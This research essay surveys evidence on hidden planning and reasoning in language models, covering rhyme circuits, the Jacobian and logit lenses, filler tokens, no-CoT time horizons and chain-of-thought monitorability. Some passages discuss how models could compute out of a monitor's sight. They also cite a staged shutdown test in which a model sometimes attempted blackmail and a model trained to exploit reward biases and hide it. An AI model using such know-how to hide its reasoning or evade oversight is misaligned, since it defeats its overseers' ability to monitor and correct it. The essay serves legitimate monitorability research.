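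Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer that each read earlier tokens independently. These heads read the last word and pass information about it to the line break. Patching that path alone redirected the rhyme in 57% of samples, about nine tenths of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

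In the large Llama and Qwen models, a probe can decode the rhyme from activations at the line break, but the model does not use it there. A researcher using only probes would have concluded that all three model families plan in roughly the same way.

The three studies disagree about what larger models do. Haiku appears to choose a word before it starts the line. Hanna and Ameisen find that planning increases with size in Qwen-3, but they see little planning over a whole line even at 14 billion parameters. Ma and Rui find a mechanism in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model that a 70-billion-parameter model lacks, so size alone can't explain the difference. They don't know whether it comes from Gemma's architecture or its training.

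Some of the disagreement is about what counts as forward planning. Hanna and Ameisen use the term because altering the rhyme features at the end of the first line changes a word that comes much later. Ma and Rui describe a similar dependence as the model repeatedly referring back to the last word. Their description seems closer to the ordinary meaning of planning, since a poet who reaches the end of a line and only then checks what it has to rhyme with hasn't planned it.

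The Gemma result doesn't quite match the one from Haiku either. Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, and the five heads carry information from the last word of the first line. Gemma may therefore have stored only a sound such as "-ight" at the line break and chosen "night" much later. Ma and Rui also didn't test whether the words in between adapted to a planned ending, and such adaptation is the strongest part of the evidence from Haiku.

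### Unspoken words in newer Claude models

More recent evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, who worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that a hidden state tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. For every layer l, the team computed

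J(l) = the average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

where h(l, t) is the hidden state at layer l and position t, h(final, t′) is the final-layer state at the same or a later position t′, and the average covers all such pairs of positions in a thousand varied prompts. Multiplying a hidden state by J(l) estimates its typical effect on the final layer. The model's own output matrix then turns that estimate into a score for every word.

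Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate a general tendency to output "spider" from the state's effects in one particular sentence. The researchers can also use the lens to replace the part of the state that stands for one word with the part that stands for another, leaving the rest unchanged.

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

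The intermediate concept had its effect earlier in the network than the answer did, by about 17% of the depth in the median case. The model evidently used the concept before it had worked out the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the vector for "ant" already contains a little of "6" and the swap just inserts the answer.

The method can also follow longer sequences. Opus 4.5 correctly calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps. In the later layers, the lens showed 21 rising to the top of the list, then 42, then 49. Activation patching confirmed the order. So this model can perform three dependent steps in one forward pass, at least when the steps are familiar arithmetic.

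Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the rhyme experiment. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" is a small example of backward planning, since the model adjusted an earlier word to suit a later one.

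A model can also compute something unrelated to what it is writing. The team told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a crookedly hung painting while evaluating 3² − 2. Midway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". None of this calculation appeared in the copied sentence. The lens almost never showed the target concepts when the instructions didn't mention them, so the experiment doesn't show that models do this unprompted.

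*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, compares the function of these representations to that of the thoughts people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning. It takes no position on whether the model experiences anything.

The lens doesn't show all of the model's computation. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of about equal length, it breaks each new line in roughly the right place, which requires it to count characters. The lens shows no numbers during this, and swapping the count doesn't move the line break. When the researchers ask for the count, numbers appear in the lens, and the same kind of swap changes the answer from 46 to 65. They suggest that the lens shows information the model has to use flexibly, but not well-practised routines. If so, it might also miss a harmful plan that had become routine.

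The lens has other limitations. It only has vectors for single tokens, so an idea such as "prompt injection" appears as two words. The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and some later ones make no sense to the researchers. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" are easy to connect, but a list of ten concepts from an agent's task may fit several plans.

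In one of Anthropic's staged safety tests, Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive intended to shut it down and was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threatening", but the model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers suppressed these and related words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The words in the lens influenced its behaviour, but someone who saw only "leverage" would have wrongly predicted blackmail every time. Anyone who monitors activations as a safeguard would face the same difficulty.

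### Search inside game-playing networks

Chess provides stronger evidence that a network can learn to search. Ma and Rui cite a study by Erik Jenner and colleagues as mechanistic evidence of learned look-ahead. The study examined the network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, without the explicit search through possible moves that the program normally uses alongside it. The squares involved in later moves of the best line had an unusually large causal influence on the move the network chose. In positions where the network identified a single best line, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

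Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in search procedure. Using probes, they found representations of where the network was going to move and in which directions it would push the boxes. Editing these representations changed its behaviour. The network also solved more puzzles when given extra time to compute before moving, and its plans developed in a way that resembled a search working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares at once.

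Training can therefore produce a planner inside a network that nobody designed to contain one, but this doesn't show that language models have learned a similar planner. A board game has fixed rules and a small set of squares, each with its own place in the network's activations, so the network can represent a route by marking the squares along it. A language model has no comparable map of the events it might write about. The Sokoban network is also recurrent, meaning it feeds its hidden state back into itself and can keep refining a plan before it moves. An ordinary language model can't do that between tokens. The Leela network works without such a loop, so this difference can't be the whole explanation.

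The training also differs, because foresight helps with almost every move in chess or Sokoban, whereas a language model can predict most words well without it. Hanna and Ameisen give another reason why training on ordinary text may do little to encourage planning. During that training, the model receives the correct next word whatever it predicted. If it fails to foresee "accountant" and predicts "a", the text still supplies "an", so the model never has to continue from its mistake. Reinforcement learning on text that the model writes itself does make it continue from its mistakes, so they suggest that it might encourage planning. If they're right, reasoning-trained models could be better at planning than the Qwen results imply.

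The planning mechanisms found so far in language models appear to be separate and task-specific. Qwen-3 uses one circuit for choosing articles and another for writing couplets, and Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning abilities develop piecemeal, starting with the common and useful cases. This is evidence against a compact general planner of the kind Yudkowsky's argument would suggest, at least in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

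### How far ahead the plans reach

The plans researchers have confirmed by intervention are short. In the article task, the model anticipates the word after the next one. Haiku's "rabbit" was the seventh word of its line, and Sonnet's "fight" was the sixth. The rhymes in Ma and Rui's experiments came about eight tokens after the line break. In each case the model anticipated a single word or sound, and the task made clear when it should appear. None of these plans is a sequence of actions in which one step depends on the result of another.

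Decisions can last longer than this. The tool-call choice studied by Esakkiraja and colleagues, which they could reverse before the reasoning began, lasted through an entire chain of thought, but it was a choice between only two options. A goal can also persist without a long plan. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide that it did so. At the start of its replies, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even for questions unrelated to that aim, such as 17 times 23. Training had built the goal into the weights, so each new reply could activate it again and the model didn't need to carry it between replies.

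In the billing example, a model that writes an import on line one for a calculation on line forty would have to anticipate something hundreds of tokens away, which none of these experiments has demonstrated. The model could also have chosen the import because that library often appears in billing code, without planning line forty.

A model may also be limited by how much it can hold at once. When Gurnee and colleagues had a model read a long list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at any point across all layers, and one or two at any single layer. When the words came from one category, the lens showed nearly all 80 members after the first few, apparently because the model was representing the category as a whole. The model also had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while keeping another concept active. Suppressing what the lens reads hurt the model's performance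 much more on mathematics problems it answered directly than on those it worked through in a chain of thought.

These results suggest that the readable part of the activations can hold a few steps but not a long list of unrelated ones. However, that part never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the hidden states, and the lens can't show how much of a plan the rest might hold.

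## Computation over tokens that carry no content

When a row of dots separates a question from its answer, the model still computes a hidden state for each dot at every layer. Attention can copy parts of the question into these hidden states and carry results from them to the answer. Researchers call such dots filler tokens, and a reader can't learn from them what the model computed.

### More positions, same number of layers

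Filler tokens let a network do more computations in parallel. The clearest example is 3SUM, a puzzle that Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) gave to small transformers in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. The input is a list of digit strings, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27. The task is to decide whether any three strings add up to zero in every digit position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. For this list the answer is yes, because the digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10 in both positions.

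Four strings make six pairs, and each dot can add a different pair in the same layer. Adding 73 and 27 digit by digit, without carrying, gives 90, which 10 would cancel, so in the next layer that dot checks the input for 10. The final token then checks whether any dot found a match. With enough dots, this takes the same few layers for a list of any length. Twelve strings make 66 pairs and 220 triples, which is a lot to compute using only the positions in the list itself.

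Other tasks have to be done one step at a time. One example is to start with 7 and apply the same rule 50 times: if the number is even, halve it, and if it's odd, triple it and add one. The first results are 22, 11, 34 and 17. The network can't start step 30 at any dot until it has finished step 29. Since attention can't carry a result back to an earlier layer, the network runs out of layers at the same step with or without dots.

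Results from circuit complexity theory are consistent with this. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) finds that filler tokens control the width of a transformer's computation, while rerunning layers controls its depth. An ordinary transformer stays within TC⁰ even with a polynomial number of filler tokens, and *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that making the network wider doesn't change this.

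A model can partly replace sequential steps with parallel computation. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, a forum post, points out that a model can prepare the second step for every possible result of the first at the same time, then discard the branches it doesn't need. But the number of branches grows quickly with the number of unknown results. If every step has ten possible results, preparing for one unknown result takes ten branches, and preparing for three in a row takes a thousand.

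### Early failures and a success with help

The first tests on large models found no benefit from filler tokens. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Written reasoning improved its score on seven of them. When they replaced the reasoning with ellipses of various lengths, up to that of the longest chain of thought, accuracy didn't rise on any set and fell slightly on some. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 either.

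Filler placed after the question can store intermediate results, since its hidden states depend on everything that came earlier. Some people thought that filler could never help, and one comment on Sachan's post argued that a fixed, meaningless prefix can't give the model any information about the task or store intermediate results. That is true of filler placed before the question, because its hidden states are the same whatever the question is.

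Goyal et al. (2023), in *Think Before You Speak*, trained models of up to a billion parameters with a pause token. The models improved when the token was present in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The largest gain was 18 points on SQuAD, which tests question answering about a passage, while the gain on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, was one point. This difference would be expected if pauses add width but not depth, although models this small also do badly at mathematics for other reasons.

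Pfau and colleagues showed that a transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters could learn to depend on filler tokens, in this case dots. It could solve 3SUM with six strings with or without the dots. With 12 strings, it scored 100% with dots and 66% without them, close to guessing, even though the version without dots was trained for five times as many steps.

But the model needed a lot of help to learn this. Half of its training examples were written solutions that taught it the parallel method by listing the sum of every pair. When the researchers trained it only on dots, its accuracy on problems with 14 strings stayed at about 71%. When they instead used written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, as steps usually do in human reasoning, the model didn't learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs. They concluded that the large models of the time were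 unlikely to benefit from dots, but that larger ones might.

### Gains that nobody trained for

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance* that recent models do benefit from such tokens. Greenblatt had models answer mathematics problems immediately, with either filler or extra copies of the problem added before the answer. Either addition raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. The first model to benefit was Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports later tests on questions that require several facts in sequence. On three-fact questions, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

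Repeating a problem differs from adding filler tokens because the repeated problem has content. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the model reads the start of a problem without knowing how it ends. When it reads a second copy, it has already seen the whole problem. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested the effect of repeating whole prompts on seven models in early 2025. Repetition clearly helped in 47 of 70 tests and clearly hurt in none. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with dots to the same length made no difference. Shaier (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, found no benefit from repeating only the question on three question-answering datasets.

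Filler and repetition helped equally in Greenblatt's mathematics tests. This suggests the models benefited mostly from the extra positions, though filler and repetition could also have produced similar gains through different mechanisms.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) ran more detailed controls in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They modelled their arithmetic problems on Greenblatt's, with five to seven nested operations in the style of ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2. They also tested multiplying four-digit numbers. Each prompt included ten solved examples with the same filler, the numbers from 1 to 100. The table gives results for models that the researchers could force to answer immediately, with 1,000 problems per test.

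| Model | Arithmetic: without → with filler | Multiplication: without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
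| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but that figure is unreliable. The model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of replies despite being told not to. The researchers discarded those replies, so the remaining problems were probably easier than average.

Filler helped Opus 4.5 more when it came after the question than before it. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised the model's multiplication score by 8.9 points, compared with 1.6 points when the filler came before. On arithmetic, the score rose 6.7 points with filler after the question and fell 1.6 points with filler before it. Removing a hint about the filler from the instructions made almost no difference, so the model wasn't simply following a suggestion to think harder. In another test, filler helped Opus 4.5 meet a simple additional requirement without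 showing the extra work in its output or losing accuracy on its main task.

The kind of filler also matters, partly for reasons unrelated to extra computation. When Baherwani and colleagues used animal names as filler with Qwen3.5-397B, its multiplication score fell from 90.6% to almost zero because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote at great length. Several kinds of filler hurt Qwen3-235B's performance when the prompt had no solved examples but improved it when there were ten. Leviathan and colleagues may have seen no gain from dots because their prompts had no solved examples and told the model that the dots were irrelevant.

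One control experiment is evidence against the idea that models work on the question while they process filler. When the prompt had no examples, counting as filler raised Qwen3-235B's multiplication score from 57.3% to 60.9%. The score was still 60.7% when Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler from attending to earlier text, including the question, so the filler positions couldn't have been multiplying the numbers. The researchers suggest that the filler changed how the answer token distributed its attention, or that its position in the text mattered. The gain was small and concerned one model, but the result means that better scores with filler aren't enough to establish hidden reasoning.

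### Reading the hidden states of dots

Brauer and colleagues provide the missing evidence for two other open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which was trained with reinforcement learning to write chains of thought. The answer to each question was an arithmetic result or a letter, as in "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The table gives the scores for each task without filler and with the best amount of filler that the team reports.

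| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% (easier version) |

The reasoning-trained Kimi K2.5 also benefited from filler when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning. Its score rose from 39% to 48% on two-fact sums and from 31% to 46% on equations. When the researchers showed it examples and told it not to reason in words, it produced the filler itself in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, counting to 25 raised its score on equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

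The team first measured attention to find out what happens at the dots. Without filler, the position where DeepSeek V3 produces its answer puts up to 15.8% of its attention on the question, peaking at layer 40. With 100 dots, it puts only 3–4% on the question at that layer and 18% on the dots. The dots attend to the question and to one another, so the answer now receives much of the information through them.

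The team then used the logit lens, a simpler version of the Jacobian lens that applies the model's output matrix directly to a hidden state in an earlier layer and lists the words that state would produce. For a sum of two atomic numbers, the first number appears at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The total appears in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 gets the sum wrong, both atomic numbers usually still appear without the total, so the model has usually recalled the facts but failed to add them.

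The strongest evidence that the model uses these values comes from transplants. Brauer and colleagues paired questions that added the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died. They replaced the second question's stored keys and values for 100 dots with those from the first. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and it became the model's output in 13% of the 500 pairs. For equations, it rose from 236th to 15th and became the output in 6.4% of pairs. In most cases the dots influenced the answer without determining it, which is unsurprising because the model could still attend to the original question.

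A more precise transplant used two-fact sums with 50 dots, which take up 53 token positions. Replacing only the 12 positions where the lens often showed the first number had 93% of the effect of replacing all 53. Replacing the other 41 had little effect. A general disturbance of the model's attention would not explain why the effect is concentrated where the number can be read. *Diffusion LLMs can think EoS-by-EoS* (2026) reports a similar result in diffusion language models, which draft a whole passage and refine it over several rounds. Replacing the hidden states of empty end-of-text tokens with those from another problem often switched the output to that of the other problem.

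The chains of equations don't require filler to add serial steps. In one problem, the model has to go from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, with each value depending on the one before, but these four steps fit easily within DeepSeek V3's 61 layers. Without filler, the intermediate values appear in the lens one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With filler, they appear in the same order of layers but across many dots. In a written chain of thought, each value appears just before the model writes it down. Filler therefore seems to make the usual single pass more reliable, perhaps because the model can compute each step at several positions. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on one task.

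They also tested whether someone who didn't know the question could recover the hidden values. Their method applies the lens to every dot in the upper half of the network, subtracts whatever is common to all examples, and lists the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then guesses from that list what the model was computing. For questions the model had answered correctly, Sonnet's top two guesses contained the right values 82–94% of the time, depending on the task and model.

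The highest figures partly reflect Sonnet's knowledge. For DeepSeek V3's two-fact sums, Sonnet recovered both numbers in 82% of cases, but in only 36% when the researchers removed all the words from the list. When they kept the words and replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, Sonnet still recovered the correct numbers in 39% of cases, presumably by working them out from the names of the elements. Sonnet's knowledge affects the equation results less because the equations contain only invented variable names and random numbers. For the equations, the lens alone found the main intermediate value in 82% of cases, and adding Sonnet barely raised that figure.

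All these targets were single numbers or names. Brauer and colleagues acknowledge that a goal or an intention to deceive would be harder to read, since it may not correspond to any one token. Their method could also miss computation that a model had learned to disguise.

### Calculation and planning

The improvement from 45% to 51% is small, and Baherwani and colleagues agree that filler helps much less than written reasoning on the same problems. But no one has reported training these models to use filler. Pfau and colleagues needed ten million examples to teach a small model to use dots for one puzzle, while large models acquired a weaker but much more general version of the ability as a by-product of ordinary training. Developers might get a larger improvement by directly rewarding models for using filler effectively.

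The one attempt to train a large model to benefit from filler tokens didn't work. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-235B, which came to use certain kinds of filler much more than others but gained no lasting advantage from them. Supervised training on examples failed too. This model benefited from filler in few settings even before training, so I hesitate to draw conclusions about stronger models.

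The size of the gain is also a poor measure of how much hidden computation takes place, because filler changes the score only on problems that the model can nearly solve. DeepSeek V3 gained three points on two-fact sums and 30 on equations, but intermediate values were visible through the lens at the dots in both cases.

The more serious limitation for studying planning is that the tasks specify what to do. When asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, the model has to recall both and add them. It doesn't have to choose a step because of what it will need later, so these experiments are good evidence of hidden calculation but only indirect evidence of hidden planning. 3SUM is closer to planning because it requires searching through combinations, but the model had to learn the method from written solutions.

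Filler should be most useful for plans that require choosing between independent options. In the billing example, an agent could check a dozen modules at once for calls to the rounding function and then decide which to open. It couldn't discover while producing filler that its change had broken the refund test, because that requires running the test. It could prepare a response to each possible outcome, but the number of branches would soon become unmanageable.

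Coding agents write a lot of text that adds little information, though they don't normally write rows of dots. Leviathan and colleagues note that reasoning-trained models often learn to repeat parts of the user's request, which might give them some of the benefit of a repeated prompt. In principle, a model could also use those token positions for calculations unrelated to the words. Baherwani and colleagues didn't test ordinary chain-of-thought text as filler. Brauer and colleagues examined a reasoning-trained model only with its written reasoning suppressed, so it remains unclear how much hidden computation such a model does when it is free to write.

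## What current models can do with no written reasoning

In the filler experiments, researchers had to stop models from reasoning in words before they could measure what the filler added. A model's score when it must answer without writing any reasoning measures its no-CoT capability. A model that can do a task this way could do it without leaving an overseer any reasoning to read.

### Making a model answer at once

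The mildest way to prevent written reasoning is to switch off the model's reasoning mode and ask for only the answer, usually after a few solved examples that show the format. A stricter way is to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "The answer is", so that the next token has to be the answer. Some companies don't let customers do this, so tests of their models have to rely on instructions to give only the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't follow those instructions on about 90% of Baherwani and colleagues' arithmetic problems.

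Discarding the replies that contain reasoning doesn't fix such a test. Suppose a model writes out its reasoning on 30 of 100 problems and answers the other 70 immediately, getting 49 of those right. Discarding the 30 replies gives a score of 70%, which is probably too high because the model probably wrote out its reasoning on the harder problems. Counting them as failures gives 49%, which is too low if the model could have answered some of them correctly without reasoning. The results show only that the model would have scored between 49% and 79% if it had answered every problem immediately.

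Reasoning that leaks into the answer is harder to detect when the answer is long. In the discussion below *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the essay's author mentions that current models sometimes reason in code comments when their chain of thought is switched off. Code without comments can also hold reasoning, since a variable name may record a decision that the model reads back later. Tests are therefore cleanest when the answer is a single number or name, though very little of an agent's work consists of such short answers.

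### From accuracy to a time horizon

A score of 45% means little without knowing how hard the problems were. A no-CoT time horizon puts the result on a scale that people can interpret: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time without written reasoning. Researchers estimate how long each problem takes a skilled person, then fit a curve to the model's results. One suitable curve is

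P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The table gives results for an invented model, first with no leaks and then with reasoning in a fifth of its replies.

| Human time per task | Correct, no leaks | Correct, with leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80% | 84% |
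| 2 minutes | 61% | 69% |
| 4 minutes | 39% | 51% |
| 8 minutes | 20% | 36% |

Without leaks, the odds of success are 4 to 1 at one minute and 1 to 4 at eight minutes. The formula gives the odds as (h/t)^β, so h^β = 4 and (h/8)^β = 1/4. Dividing the first equation by the second gives 8^β = 16, so β = 4/3 and the horizon h is 4^(3/4), or about 2.8 minutes. With real data, a program fits β and h to all the results at once.

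The last column assumes that the model always answers correctly when it writes out its reasoning. Under that assumption, success falls to 50% at about 4.1 minutes, so leaked reasoning in a fifth of the replies lengthens the apparent horizon by almost half.

Even a clean horizon needs careful interpretation, because the tasks that take people longest aren't always the hardest for models. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes most people a few minutes on paper, but in Baherwani and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 immediately got 72% of such problems right. A test made up of these problems would therefore give the model a horizon of minutes, even though multiplication never requires it to decide what to do. The same model might fail a puzzle that a person solves in 20 seconds by trying two moves and rejecting one.

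### Questions that need two or three facts

Multi-hop questions require a model to recall one fact and use it to recall another. A typical example, from Yang, Kassner and colleagues' *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model has to recall that she was born in 1984 and then that the United States hosted that year's Games.

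A model could also get this right without using the year 1984. Johansson's name often appears near "United States" in ordinary text, and the United States is a good guess for many questions about countries. To exclude the first shortcut, Yang and colleagues removed questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in the training data. They also tried not to count guesses based on how common an answer is.

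Inventing the facts also excludes shortcuts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on made-up facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models failed to answer questions that required combining two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, a model trained to believe that an imaginary woman was born in Lisbon might name the river that flows through her birthplace, even though no training text could have linked that river to her.

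The success shows that models can take two such steps internally. The failure may come from the way fine-tuning stores facts. The second lookup must happen in a later layer than the first, and a fact learned from a few documents may be available only in layers the computation has already passed. A fact repeated across thousands of documents may be available at several depths. This conjecture would explain the difference in results between invented and real facts.

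The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its summary that this simple test matters because, if models were fundamentally unable to combine two facts without writing, many complex agent tasks would also require a chain of thought. The success with one invented fact means we can't rely on such a general limit for reassurance, and both models are now old. But the experiments tested facts stored in the weights, while an agent's facts are mostly in files it has just read.

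Scores on questions that combine several facts also depend on whether the model knows each fact. If it recalls each of three facts 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it will recall all three only 73% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro scored 18% on three-fact questions without filler, but some of its errors may be failures of recall rather than reasoning. To separate recall from reasoning, a test has to ask for each fact alone and count only the questions whose facts the model knows.

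### How much an extra layer adds

Each lookup takes some layers, so deeper networks should be able to do more without written reasoning. According to the essay on Astra's architecture, whose author worked on a paper about no-CoT time horizons, multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 was enough to double the horizon. If that relationship held generally, the horizon would grow as the number of layers to the power of about 2.6 (ln 2 / ln 1.3), so doubling the layers would make the horizon about six times as long.

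The essay's author warns that the experiments behind this figure, which used open-weight models, had several confounders, and has little confidence in the exact number. Model size is an obvious possible confounder. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth in open models grows with the fourth root of the parameters used per token, so a model with 1.3 times the layers would typically use nearly three times the parameters. It would probably also be trained on more data. Any of these differences could lengthen the horizon.

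Adding layers may not be enough on its own. In Xu and colleagues' star-graph experiments, a small transformer still failed at depth four with 32 layers instead of eight. But that experiment tested whether the model could discover a method from scratch, and a pretrained model with more layers might get further with methods it already has.

The figure matters for designs that run the same layers several times, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does, according to press reports. The essay's author expects repeated layers to add less than new ones. The essay also cites Joey Yudelson's rough estimate that six to eight times as many layers would double a model's ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents pursue a secret side task. At the rate above, that many layers would multiply the no-CoT horizon by 110 to 240. Both estimates are shaky, but together they imply that a much longer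 horizon would bring a fairly modest gain in evasion.

### OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle

OpenAI knows in detail how its models were trained, so it can compare them in ways outsiders can't. In November 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* by Pachocki and colleagues examined the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a network learns to predict ordinary text, and the result is called a base model. The study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

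Pachocki and colleagues used two proxies for monitorability, the degree to which an overseer can identify relevant facts about a model's actions. No-CoT capability is how much a model can do without writing a chain of thought. CoT controllability is how well a model can change the form or content of its chain of thought when told to. A model that can do this might also be able to keep information out of the text. They found that better prediction in the base model and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. They call both proxies imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale.

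The measure of prediction is perplexity, usually reported as its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens in a text the model hasn't trained on, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Lower log-perplexity is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes two more. The last column converts each value into the typical probability of the correct token, e^(−log-perplexity), assuming natural logarithms.

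| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| An OpenAI model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

Microsoft used the same test text and tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens) as OpenAI, so its value can be compared directly with OpenAI's. Microsoft's value is close to the one for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

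These small differences multiply over a passage. A model at 0.76 would give a typical 100-token passage about ten billion times the probability GPT-3.5 gave it.

Learning to predict text better could improve a model's ability to reason without a written chain of thought, because people leave much of their reasoning out of what they write. If a textbook says "17 × 24 = 408" without showing the working, a model can give "408" a high probability only if it remembers the product or calculates it within one forward pass. The same applies when a writer states a conclusion but leaves out the argument because it seems too obvious. Training on ordinary text therefore rewards a model for doing briefly and internally the reasoning that a reasoning-trained model would write out at length.

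*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a December 2026 post by draganover, compiles evidence that base models' perplexities correlate strongly with the no-CoT capabilities of the models fine-tuned from them. It concludes that improving perplexity consistently increases no-CoT ability, and that architecture changes can increase it further. According to the post, OpenAI has published the relationship between perplexity and no-CoT time horizons for its models, and draganover calls on other leading developers to do the same.

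A correlation across a company's models can't establish that much, because larger models tend to predict better, have more layers and know more facts, so perplexity and depth may both reflect the same general improvement. A more decisive experiment would train models of different depths to the same perplexity and compare their no-CoT horizons. If the deeper models had longer horizons, perplexity alone would be an inadequate warning sign.

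Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. On this reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. If no-CoT capability follows perplexity, it should have grown slowly over those years while capability with a chain of thought grew quickly. That widening gap would be good for monitoring.

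That trend may not continue. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI now has models below 0.8. A new base model can raise performance both with and without written reasoning, so a growing total horizon no longer implies that models depend more on text.

The comparison with GPT-4 is uncertain, however. Mowshowitz mentions concerns that the graph may not correct for a change of tokeniser after GPT-4, and that its shape may be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little text to test the models on. Perplexity also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, and reinforcement learning could improve no-CoT capability.

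Cost may also give companies that serve millions of requests a reason to choose models that write less reasoning. Inc. Russia cites earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model that wrote less. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation.

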